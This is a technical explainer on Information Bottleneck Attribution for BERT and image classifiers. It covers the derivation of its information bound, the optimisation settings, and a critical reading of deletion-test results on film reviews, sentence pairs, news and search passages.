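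The noise comes from a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation across many inputs. For images, the documentation of Schulz and colleagues' IBA software recommends estimating both from about 10,000 samples. The later layers were trained on activations of a certain size, so noise on the wrong scale could ruin the prediction for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

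The match is only approximate. If λ is 0.5 for every text, the activation and the noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so Z has only half the variance of R. *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on a BERT model that ranks search results, acknowledges that the noisy vectors don't always have the same mean and covariance as the originals.

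To find good mask weights, IBA writes each one as

λ = sigmoid(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α))

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change α freely without pushing λ out of its range.

### Balancing prediction against information

The mask should preserve the prediction while letting through as little as possible. In the language of information theory, it should maximise

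I[Z; Y] − β × I[R; Z]

Here Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. β sets how heavily the method penalises retained information.

Neither term is easy to compute. For the first, Schulz and colleagues substitute the classifier's usual training loss, the cross-entropy −ln p(y | Z), which is low when the model still gives the target class y a high probability. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* supports this substitution with a proof for inputs close to the one under explanation. For the second term, Schulz and colleagues use an upper bound, L_I. The loss that IBA minimises is then

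L = L_CE + β × L_I

The formulas below measure information in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Keeping a nat is worthwhile only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than β.

### Deriving the upper bound

The bound relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[ln p/q]

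E_P is the average over values drawn from P. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if P and Q swap places. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

I[R; Z] = E_R[KL(P(Z | R) ‖ P(Z))]

P(Z | R) is the distribution of the noisy vector when the original vector is known. It is simple because only the noise is random. P(Z) is the distribution of the noisy vector over all possible inputs, and computing it would mean integrating over every hidden vector the layer could produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with Q(Z), a normal distribution with independent dimensions, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The noise also follows Q(Z).

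To see what this replacement does, multiply and divide by q(Z) inside the logarithm:

I[R; Z] = E[ln p(Z | R) / p(Z)]

= E[ln p(Z | R) / q(Z)] + E[ln q(Z) / p(Z)]

= E_R[KL(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))] − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The last term can't be negative before the minus sign, so dropping it can only make the result larger:

I[R; Z] ≤ E_R[KL(P(Z | R) ‖ Q(Z))] = L_I

In their 2020 and 2021 papers, Jiang and colleagues reverse the arguments of the dropped term, printing it as KL(Q(Z) ‖ P(Z)). P(Z) has to come first because the average is over the actual distribution of Z. Schulz and colleagues made a mistake in the same equation in their paper and corrected it after a reader pointed it out.

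The slip makes the equation before the bound wrong, but the bound still holds because both versions of the term are non-negative. For a single activation that really is normally distributed, with λ fixed at 0.5, the bound is 0.443 nats and the dropped term is 0.097, which leaves a mutual information of 0.347 (the numbers are rounded). With the arguments reversed, the dropped term would be 0.153, and the equation would give 0.290.

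Even in this ideal case, L_I overstates the information by more than a quarter, because Z varies less than Q(Z) assumes. Treating the dimensions as independent increases the overestimate, because information shared by several dimensions is counted more than once. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* adds that the overestimate grows towards the early layers of an image network, which is one reason the choice of layer affects the scores.

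### From one activation to a token's score

For a known activation r, the noisy version is normally distributed with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions, the first with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and the second with μ₂ and σ₂, is

ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²] / (2σ₂²) − ½

Inserting the two distributions and writing z = (r − μ)/σ for the standardised activation gives

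KL = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z²] − ½

The small z counts how many standard deviations the activation lies from its mean. With λ = 0.5 and z = 2, the result is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats. With λ = 0.5 and z = 0, it is 0.693 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.318 nats. Other values look like this:

| Mask weight λ | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
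| 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.443 | 0.818 |
| 0.9 | 1.808 | 2.213 | 3.428 |
| 0.993 | 4.507 | 5.000 | 6.480 |

An activation exactly at its mean still gets a positive score. If half of the signal passes through, for example, Z stays closer to the mean than pure noise would, which gives the next layer evidence that the activation was near its mean. As λ approaches 1, the score grows without limit, because a noise-free channel could transmit a real number with unlimited precision.

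The table also shows that the score depends on the hidden vector as well as the mask weight λ. If two tokens have the same λ, the one with the more unusual hidden vector scores higher.

Jiang and colleagues sum the results over a position's 768 dimensions to get the token's attribution score. If every λ at "wonderful" were 0.5 and z² averaged 1, the score would be 768 × 0.443, or about 340 nats.

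With β = 0.00001, the value that Jiang and colleagues use for film reviews, these 340 nats add 0.0034 to the loss. Suppose that replacing the vector at "wonderful" with noise would lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.40. The cross-entropy would rise from 0.05 to 0.92, far more than the 0.0034 saved, so keeping the vector gives a lower loss. If noise at "the" does not change the prediction, keeping that vector only adds 0.0034 to the loss, and the optimiser should close the mask there.

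### Running the optimisation

IBA fits a new mask for every text. The procedure on BERT is as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of the chosen layer's activations.
2. Set every α to 5, so that every λ starts at about 0.993 and almost everything passes through.
3. Make ten copies of the text's hidden vectors and mix each copy with different noise.
4. Run the copies through the remaining layers and compute the loss for the target class.
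5. Adjust all the α values to reduce the loss, with a learning rate of 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten optimisation steps.
7. Insert the final λ values into the formula above and add up the results for each token.

With ten copies at each of ten steps, each text needs 100 noisy runs. Jiang and colleagues needed about ten hours for 25,000 texts, or roughly 1.4 seconds each.

A learning rate of 1 would be far too high for training BERT itself, but it suits the short schedule here. Schulz and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step while the gradient keeps the same sign. Ten steps are therefore about enough to take α from 5 to −5, and λ from 0.993 to 0.007. With a much smaller learning rate, most of the mask would still be open at the end.

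The ten copies reduce the effect of chance but don't eliminate it. Schulz and colleagues report that heat maps may vary slightly between runs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) are more critical, arguing in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* that the noise creates many local optima, so different runs can settle in different ones.

Schulz and colleagues also built a faster version, the Readout Bottleneck, in which a second network learns from the whole training set to predict the mask. Once trained, it needs no optimisation for a new image. They generally recommend the slower method of fitting a mask to each image, which did better in most of their tests and which Jiang and colleagues adapted.

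### The effect of β

If β is too low, the mask stays mostly open, and if it is too high, the mask also removes information the prediction needs. Schulz and colleagues measured both effects on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. They set β relative to k, the number of activations in the layer, because L_I is a sum over those activations. The table shows the retained information per activation and the accuracy with the noise added. Without the bottleneck, the accuracy was 76.0%.

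| β | Information per activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

The accuracy reaches 100% because the optimisation uses the correct label and removes evidence against it, not because noise makes ResNet-50 a better classifier. At 100/k, it also removes evidence for the label, and the accuracy drops sharply. At 1000/k and above, all the information is gone and the heat map is uniform.

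Schulz and colleagues report 2.500 for the untouched mask, but their formula with α = 5 gives about 5.0 nats per activation on average, so the information figures are best read relative to one another.

For BERT, Jiang and colleagues suggest

β ≈ 10 × L_CE / L_I

For the 13-token review, L_I starts at about 9,984 × 5.0, or 50,000 nats. With a probability of 0.95 for "positive", the cross-entropy is 0.051, and the rule gives a β of about 0.00001. The information term therefore starts ten times as large as the cross-entropy, so closing the mask initially reduces the loss most.

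Jiang and colleagues use this value, 10⁻⁵, for film reviews, news articles and MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For RTE, a much smaller set of sentence pairs, they use 10⁻⁴. Unlike the image version, theirs doesn't adjust β to the length of each text. In Schulz and colleagues' units, 10⁻⁵ is about 0.1/k for a 13-token review and 3.9/k for one of 512 tokens. Each nat adds the same amount to the loss in both texts, but the information term has more weight relative to the cross-entropy in the long one.

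They also tested how far β can fall before the method stops working. On IMDB, with β at 10⁻⁶ and below, the deletion curve looked much like the one from using the layer's raw activations as scores, so the optimisation added almost nothing.

This follows from the formula. If every λ stays near 0.993, each dimension contributes about 4.51 + 0.49z² to a token's score. The 4.51 is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on the sum of z², which measures how far a token's vector lies from the average. The target class no longer affects the score, even though the numbers still look like measurements of information.

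Zhu and colleagues consider this dependence on β one of the main weaknesses of bottleneck methods, since different values can produce entirely different explanations. A deletion test can help choose β, but using the same test to compare IBA with other methods then gives IBA an advantage.

### The image version and its results

In a convolutional network, R is a stack of channels, and IBA computes one number for each channel at each position in the grid. Schulz and colleagues add up these numbers across the channels at each position, just as Jiang and colleagues add them up across a token's 768 dimensions. The image version then needs two more steps.

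One difference between the image and text versions is smoothing. Some layers of a convolutional network skip part of their input, for example by processing only every second position. Without smoothing, the mask learns this pattern and a grid appears in the heat map, so Schulz and colleagues blur the mask at every step of the optimisation. BERT's layers skip no positions, and Jiang and colleagues do not blur the mask. Blurring would also make little sense for text, where an important "not" can stand next to an unimportant "the".

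The other step is resizing the map to fit the photograph. BERT doesn't need it because it has one position per token at every layer.

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older image classifier with 16 layers. Their degradation test is a deletion test that replaces image tiles of 8 × 8 or 14 × 14 pixels with a constant colour. They ran it twice, deleting the most important tiles first and then the least important first. The result is the area between the two curves, so a method scores high only if it identifies both the most and the least important tiles well.

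They also checked the scores against boxes that people had drawn around the main object. If a box covers n pixels, the result is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. This test used 11,849 images in which the box covered less than a third of the picture.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8 × 8 | ResNet-50, 14 × 14 | VGG-16, 8 × 8 | VGG-16, 14 × 14 | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, boxes |
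|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a modified form of backpropagation. It beat IBA in one degradation column, ResNet-50 with 14 × 14 tiles, and trailed it by 0.007 to 0.027 in the others.

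Such small leads are hard to interpret, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings by searching for those that scored best on the degradation test. For the other methods, they used the settings that each method's inventors recommended. With some tuning, Guided Grad-CAM might have closed the gap.

IBA beats the next best method by a much larger margin in the box test, 0.152 on both networks. But this test measures plausibility, so faithful scores should do badly on it if a network recognises trains by their tracks.

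The advantage over integrated gradients is large in every column, and Jiang and colleagues later found an advantage on film reviews as well.

### What a score of zero guarantees

According to Schulz and colleagues, IBA can guarantee that the network doesn't need regions with a score of zero for its prediction. None of the gradient and attention methods offers such a guarantee. Their argument is that L_I is an upper bound on the mutual information, so if L_I is zero for a region, no information from that region gets through.

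The bound applies to an average over many inputs, whereas a heat map shows the KL divergence for one input. But the formula for a single activation leads to the same conclusion. The KL divergence is zero only if λ is zero, and the next layer then receives pure noise in that dimension. If the model still predicts the target class, it evidently did not need the original activation. In practice, the sigmoid never quite reaches zero, so the guarantee applies approximately to scores close to zero.

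Before relying on a low score, one should check that the model still predicts the target class with the noise in place. At β = 1000/k, Schulz and colleagues' mask removed everything, and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. Every region then scored near zero, even though the image as a whole was clearly necessary.

Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use information from a zero-scored region when there is no noise, even though that information isn't necessary. They also note that if a photograph shows the same kind of object several times, the mask may discard some of the evidence. Likewise, in the review with both "wonderful" and "superb", the optimized mask may keep one word and replace the other with noise, even if the unmodified model uses both. The guarantee applies to all the discarded positions together, and only if the other positions keep the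 information the mask leaves them.

For BERT, the guarantee has a further limit because it applies to positions in the chosen layer, not to words in the input. By the ninth layer, attention may have carried the information from "wonderful" to "acting" or to [CLS]. Adding noise at the position of "wonderful" would then have little effect on the prediction, so the position would get a low score, although deleting the word from the review could still change the prediction. After the twelfth layer, the classifier reads only [CLS], so even replacing every word's position with noise would not affect the result.

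In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to several layers. They insert a bottleneck after each of these layers and use a single λ per token, shared across the layers and all dimensions of the vector. They share it across dimensions because the same dimension can represent different features in different layers. A token with a score of zero is then unnecessary in every layer that has a bottleneck. The guarantee still doesn't cover information that moves to another position before the first bottleneck.

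Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, also questions the faithfulness of a bottleneck added after training, because this tests the model under conditions that it wasn't optimised for. The noise gives BERT's later layers half-random vectors, which they never received during training. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input, and the optimisation doesn't separate the two.

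Murphy instead builds the bottlenecks into vision transformers from the start and trains the models with a similar penalty on information. The least restricted of these models was within about one percentage point of an ordinary model's accuracy. Building in the bottlenecks removes the mismatch between training and testing, but it requires training a new model, so it can't explain why an existing BERT classifier labelled a review "positive".

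### Scores without a sign

An IBA score is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. It measures only how much information the bottleneck kept at a position. AttCAT and integrated gradients, by contrast, can give "wonderful" a positive score and "thin" a negative one.

If the target class is "positive", noise at "thin" tends to raise that class's probability. Closing the mask there lowers both parts of the loss, so "thin" should end up with a score close to zero. But "the" also scores close to zero, because it makes no difference either way. A low score can therefore mean either that a word is evidence against the class or that it is irrelevant to it.

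A high score doesn't prove support either. Zhu and colleagues show this with a bottleneck method for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In a picture with a dog and a cat, the method still highlighted the cat's face when the subject was the dog. They propose another method that identifies features with a negative effect. It controls all dimensions with a single λ and lets the noise shrink to zero, which also removes the differences between runs.

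One could also run IBA a second time with "negative" as the target class. The optimisation would then favour keeping "thin" and discarding "wonderful". Comparing the two sets of scores could help separate opposing words from irrelevant ones, though this would double the computation.

The missing sign matters more when a deletion test starts with the lowest scores than when it starts with the highest, where "thin" and "the" both come late in the order. With the lowest scores first, a method with signed scores would delete "thin" first, which should raise the probability of "positive", whereas IBA's scores give no reason to delete "thin" before "the".

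## What happened when the top-ranked words were deleted from film reviews?

IBA scores positions inside the network, where attention has already mixed the tokens, so its scores don't directly show what would happen if a word were deleted from the text. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested this for BERT by deleting the highest-ranked tokens from the text and running the model again. They compared the results with those from deleting tokens ranked by LIME or integrated gradients, or chosen at random.

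### The texts and the procedure

The largest of their datasets was IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews in its test set. Stanford, which published it as the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the reviews on its official page as "highly polar". According to the documentation on Hugging Face, positive reviews gave the film at least 7 out of 10 and negative ones at most 4, and the two labels are equally common. Without lukewarm reviews, the task is fairly easy for BERT. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, reduced BERT-base's error rate on IMDB to about 5.4%.

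The other datasets were AG News (7,600 news articles on four topics), MNLI and RTE. In the last two, the model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. MNLI has 9,815 "matched" pairs from the genres in the training data and 9,832 "mismatched" pairs from other genres. RTE has only 277 pairs.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and ranked the tokens of every text in four ways. They took IBA's scores after layer 9, or after layer 10 for RTE. Then they ran the deletion test on each ranking until no tokens were left.

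They ran these deletions on the original model, without the bottleneck. Otherwise a large β could have lowered the probability simply by letting more noise into the network, and IBA would have looked better than it was.

### The results at 11%

The table gives the average drop in the target class's probability after the top 11% of tokens had gone. A larger number is better.

| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
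|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

On IMDB, the tokens that IBA ranked highest mattered far more than the others. Deleting them lowered the probability about 2.5 times as much as deleting the top tokens of integrated gradients, and about 20 times as much as deleting random ones. The reviews average 292 tokens by Sun and colleagues' count, so 11% is about 32 tokens. (About one review in eight exceeds BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the average that BERT actually reads is somewhat lower.)

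Random deletion causes a drop almost ten times as large on MNLI as on IMDB. A review can lose 32 random tokens and still be obviously positive, but whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, IBA highlights "never" as the reason for predicting a contradiction. The datasets are therefore better compared after subtracting the random drop, which leaves IBA with 0.218 on IMDB and 0.268 on the matched part of MNLI, and the next best method with 0.079 and 0.138. IBA's lead is large on both datasets, but relatively larger on film reviews.

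The RTE result is much weaker evidence. IBA leads integrated gradients by 0.016 over 277 pairs, and the paper does not report how much the drops vary. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the standard error of the average would be 0.012, and a gap of 0.016 could easily be chance. Under the same assumption, the standard error on IMDB would be about 0.001, and the gap there is 0.139.

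On AG News, IBA comes third, behind LIME and integrated gradients. This contradicts the abstract, where Jiang and colleagues say that IBA outperforms both methods on four datasets. They repeat the claim in the conclusion and include document classification, which is the AG News task. At the 11% level, IBA leads on three of the four datasets, or in four of the five rows if MNLI counts twice. They are more careful when discussing the full deletion curves, where they claim that IBA causes the largest loss of probability only for IMDB and the two parts of MNLI.

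The AG News figures are also very small for every method. Articles there average 44 tokens, so 11% is about five. Removing those tokens lowered the average probability by no more than 0.036 under any of the rankings, perhaps because many of the words in a news article indicate its topic.

The choice of β might have hurt IBA on these short texts. In Schulz and colleagues' units, the β of 10⁻⁵ is about 0.3/k for a 44-token article and 2.2/k for a 292-token review, whereas the image version did best between 1/k and 10/k, so the mask may have stayed too open on AG News. But this can't be the whole explanation, because IBA did well with the same β on MNLI, whose sentence pairs are also short.

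### A curve of what remains

Besides the drops at 11%, Jiang and colleagues plotted the whole course of the deletion, from the full text to nothing. The vertical axis of these plots is easy to misread. They call it the "normalized probability drop" and define it as

d = (p̄ − m) / (o − m)

Here p̄ is the average probability of the target class after a given amount of deletion, o is the same average on the full texts, and m is the lowest average any method reaches when all the tokens have been deleted.

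Suppose the probability is 0.95 on the full text, 0.60 after some deletions and 0.40 when nothing is left. The drop is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. But the formula gives

d = (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.20 / 0.55 = 0.36

This is the share of the probability that remains, counted from the floor of 0.40. The share lost is 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. The values 0.35 and 0.36 are close only by coincidence. Since d starts at 1 before any deletion and ends at 0, a good method has a curve that falls quickly. Schulz and colleagues use the same formula for images but don't call the result a drop, and they state that a score of 1 corresponds to the original performance.

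Normalising helps because the floor differs between tasks. On IMDB the floor is 0.5, which can be worked out in advance. Every review becomes the same empty input once all its words are deleted. If BERT gives that input a probability q of being positive, the true label gets q for the half of the reviews that are positive and 1 − q for the half that are negative, so the average is 0.5 for any q.

The floor of 0.5, where the model is only guessing, limits how large a drop can reasonably get. BERT's error rate is about 5%, so its average probability for the correct label is probably around 0.94, which makes the largest reasonable drop about 0.44. By this rough estimate, deleting IBA's top 11% of tokens causes about half of that drop, and deleting those of integrated gradients causes about a fifth. On AG News, which has four topics, the floor should be nearer 0.25 and the largest reasonable drop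 nearer 0.7, so a drop of 0.036 is only about 5% of it.

The probability can also fall below the floor before all the words are deleted. If a mostly positive review contains a few complaints and the praise is deleted first, the remaining text is a negative review, and BERT may be more confident that it is negative than it would be about an empty text. d is then negative for a while and rises again as the complaints are deleted.

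### What an average drop of 0.229 means

It would be natural to read 0.229 as saying that BERT changed its mind about 23% of the reviews, but an average can't show this. Three very different outcomes would all give roughly the same figure, if every review starts at 0.95:

| What happens to the reviews | Average drop | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| All fall to 0.72 | 0.23 | none |
| A quarter fall to 0.05, the rest stay at 0.95 | 0.23 | 25% |
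| Half fall to 0.49, the rest stay at 0.95 | 0.23 | 50% |

In the first case, the deletions make BERT less certain about every review but don't change any of its classifications. In the second, a quarter of the reviews depend heavily on a few words and the rest don't depend on them at all. Telling these possibilities apart would require the distribution of the drops, or at least the accuracy after deletion, but Jiang and colleagues report neither.

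The average also does not show how much evidence the model lost, because a confident prediction must lose more evidence than a doubtful one for the same drop in probability. To fall from 0.999 to 0.77, the gap between the two logits must shrink from 6.9 to 1.2, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.47 only requires the gap to go from 0.8 to −0.1.

None of this undermines the order of the methods on IMDB, since all four rankings were tested on the same reviews with the same model, but it makes 0.229 useful mainly for comparison. The number also isn't proof that the deleted words drove the prediction, because a text with 32 words removed is an unusual input for BERT.

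### Small budgets for LIME and integrated gradients

How well LIME and integrated gradients work depends on how many times they run the model. Jiang and colleagues used very few runs, with 100 altered copies of each text for LIME and ten steps between the baseline and the text for integrated gradients. They attribute both choices to their graphics card's 11 gigabytes of memory.

LIME normally uses far more than 100 copies. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their sentiment experiments on book and DVD reviews. They trained simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per text, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it found over 90% of them on average. BERT is much harder to approximate than these classifiers, but the result shows that LIME can rank words well with enough copies.

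The shortage matters most for long texts. LIME estimates one coefficient per word, and a review of 292 tokens probably contains more than 100 different words. With fewer copies than coefficients, many linear models fit the copies perfectly, and LIME has little basis for choosing between them. A news article of 44 tokens doesn't have this problem. The results fit this explanation fairly well. LIME does worse than integrated gradients on IMDB, about as well on AG News, and slightly better on MNLI. RTE is an exception, since LIME hardly beats random deletion there.

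Memory limits how many copies the card can process at once, not how many it can process in total, so Jiang and colleagues could have run more copies in batches. The real obstacle would have been time. They report these averages for 25,000 texts:

| Method | Setting | Hours for 25,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10 steps | 2 |
| IBA | 10 steps with 10 noisy copies each | 10 |
| LIME | 100 copies | 13 |

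If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, running LIME with 5,000 copies per review would have taken 650 hours, or 27 days. Running it that way on a random sample of 1,000 reviews, the number Jiang and colleagues used to compare layers, would have taken about 26 hours and been a much fairer test.

Integrated gradients took less time than IBA and could have used about 50 steps in the ten hours that IBA needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, which usually bring the sum of the scores to within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding more if the sum is further off. For a translation model, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. Larger language models may also need more steps than BERT. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and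 1,000 for Qwen.

However, a deletion test uses only the order of the scores, which may stabilize in far fewer steps than the exact values do. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) compared 20 steps with 300 on three image networks and found a rank correlation above 0.998. Going from 10 steps to 50 would change little if BERT behaves like these networks, but the IMDB figure of 0.090 could be a substantial underestimate if it behaves more like the translation model. Jiang and colleagues also don't specify which baseline input they used, and the scores depend on it.

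I therefore think the comparison with LIME on IMDB is close to uninformative about LIME itself. IBA's lead over integrated gradients is more credible, because limiting that method to ten steps is a less drastic cut and the gap is large. But IBA also had an advantage because Jiang and colleagues used deletion tests on IMDB to compare its layers and values of β, and they report no such search for the other two methods.

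### The same test on search results

A year later, Jiang and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a different task and a larger model. In this task, a search system first uses BM25, a formula based mainly on matching words, to collect 1,000 candidate passages for a query. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, then takes the query together with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage is relevant. The system sorts the passages by this estimate.

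The test covered the 6,980 queries in the development set of MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. Jiang and colleagues again deleted the top 11% of tokens, this time leaving special tokens such as [CLS] in place:

| Ranking | Drop in probability |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.265 |
| IBA | 0.565 |

IBA again causes the largest drop, 0.565, slightly more than twice the 0.265 for integrated gradients. The paper's prose instead gives drops of 61.3% and 29.0%. These appear to be shares of the largest possible drop from the full text, which would then be about 0.92 (0.565/0.613) or 0.91 (0.265/0.290).

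This range explains much of the difference from the film reviews. In a sample of 1,000 relevant passages, BERT's average probability of relevance was 0.939, so the probability with all the words deleted must be around 0.02. Such a low value makes sense because most passages are irrelevant to most queries, so a model with nothing to read should predict irrelevance. The probability can therefore drop about twice as far as on IMDB, where the model gives an empty review a probability of 0.5. As a share of the largest possible drop, IBA's results on the two tasks are fairly similar, at 61% here and roughly half on film reviews.

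The deleted tokens can also come from the query. Queries averaged 9.2 tokens and passages about 80, so 11% of a pair is about ten tokens, enough to delete an entire query of average length and leave nothing for the passage to be relevant to. In the examples they print, IBA's top ten tokens come from both the query and the passage. For the query "how much did nra give to congress", the top ten include "much" from the query and "million" and the dollar sign from the passage. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much of the drop came from deleting query tokens and how much from deleting passage tokens.

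LIME oddly scored worse than random deletion. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its high memory use may have reduced its quality. But too few copies should make LIME's ranking noisy, and a purely noisy ranking would score about 0.135, like the random one. To score 0.043, LIME must have consistently ranked unimportant tokens first. One possible cause is that LIME gives only a limited number of words a nonzero score. If fewer than 11% of the words in the text have one, the sorting procedure has to break ties among the rest, for example by position.

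In the same study, reversing the order of the sentences in a passage, without deleting any words, lowered the probability of relevance from 0.939 to 0.897. This drop of 0.042 is about the same as the drop from deleting LIME's top tokens.

### Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first

The 2020 experiment deleted tokens only from the top of the importance ranking, although Schulz and colleagues had run their image test in both directions. In the search study, Jiang and colleagues added a version of the reverse test. They took relevant passages that BERT had ranked first and deleted the lowest-scored tokens one at a time until each passage fell behind the second-ranked one. They left the competing passages intact.

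On average, a passage stayed in first place until 18.5 of its tokens (22.5%) were deleted, even though the deletions left its sentences incomplete. Jiang and colleagues conclude that passages contain a good deal of redundant material.

The result is harder to interpret as a test of IBA because the experiment wasn't repeated with any other word ranking. If random deletions had also taken 18 tokens to dislodge a passage, IBA's low scores would contain no useful information. The number of deletions also depends on the passage's lead over the second one, since a passage far ahead can lose many important words before it falls behind, while one barely ahead may fall behind after losing a single comma.

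In a second version, Jiang and colleagues also allowed deletions from the query, and the passage lost first place after only 8.9 deletions, or 10.4% of the combined tokens. They explain that deleting query words quickly lowers the score. That is plausible, but it is also a problem for the ranking. Adding the query gives the procedure more tokens to choose from, and it still deletes the lowest-scored ones first. If the scores were accurate and each token's effect were independent of the others, the passage should have stayed in first place for at least as many deletions as before. It stayed there for about half as many, which suggests that IBA scored some query tokens too low. Token mixing could be the reason, since a query word's own position can get a low score once its information has moved elsewhere.

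Cutting words from every passage did more harm than cutting them only from the first. Jiang and colleagues measured the quality of the whole ranking with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant passage is always at the top, 0.5 if it is always second, and so on. It was 0.411 with intact passages and fell to 0.311 on average when each passage kept 90% of its tokens, though the best choice of tokens gave 0.392. A top passage can therefore stay at the top after losing a fifth of its words if the other passages are intact, but removing a tenth of the words from all passages makes the search results noticeably worse.

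## What information does each layer of BERT hold?

Judging whether token mixing explains IBA's low scores for some query words requires knowing what a layer contains. Studies use the word "information" for three different quantities: what all the vectors of a layer together retain about the text, what the vector at one position holds, and how easily a classifier can read the label from the vectors. The first can't increase with depth, but the other two can rise or fall. Studies that seem to disagree are often measuring different quantities.

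### What a whole layer retains

Each layer of a trained BERT computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else. Anything one can work out from the vectors after layer 9 can therefore also be worked out from those after layer 8, by running layer 9 first. In the notation of mutual information, with X for the text and Hˡ for all the vectors after layer l:

I[X; H¹²] ≤ I[X; H¹¹] ≤ … ≤ I[X; H⁰]

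The inequality allows information loss but doesn't imply it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and generate the next token, almost surely lose no information. Two different texts produce different hidden vectors, even at the last position alone.

The proof treats the distance between the two texts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters for which it isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it. They also compared 100,000 texts with one another, about five billion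 pairs, and found no two with the same vector.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT, but BERT is built from the same kinds of smooth components, so a similar result seems likely. If it holds, every layer retains the whole review, and the total information in each layer doesn't help in choosing between them.

Retained information may still be hard to use. The two closest texts in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, were only 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. To recover a text from one layer's vectors, Nikolaou and colleagues try candidates for the first token until one produces the matching vector, then do the same for the second, and so on. This method worked for all 100 prompts they tried on GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. It wouldn't work on BERT, where even the first vector depends on the whole text.

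### How tokens mix

In each layer, attention adds information from other positions to a vector, while the residual connection preserves the old vector. As a simplified model, suppose every position in our 13-token review attends equally to all 13 tokens, and each layer outputs the average of the attention result and the old vector. After one layer, a token's own share of its vector is 54%, which is half from the residual connection plus one thirteenth of the other half. Its share falls to 9.1% after six layers and 7.7% after twelve, about the same as in a completely even mixture.

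The vectors nevertheless remain distinguishable. The attention result is the same at every position, so each layer halves the difference between the vectors at "wonderful" and "acting". After twelve layers, the difference is 4,096 times smaller than at the start, but it still points in the same direction, and a classifier could amplify it. Without residual connections, all 13 vectors would be identical after the first layer, and nothing could separate them again.

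The percentages are only illustrative, because BERT's attention is far from even and its layers do much more than average their inputs. But a 2021 result that Nikolaou and colleagues cite shows a similar trend. In networks made only of attention layers, the vectors lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, so they quickly become almost alike.

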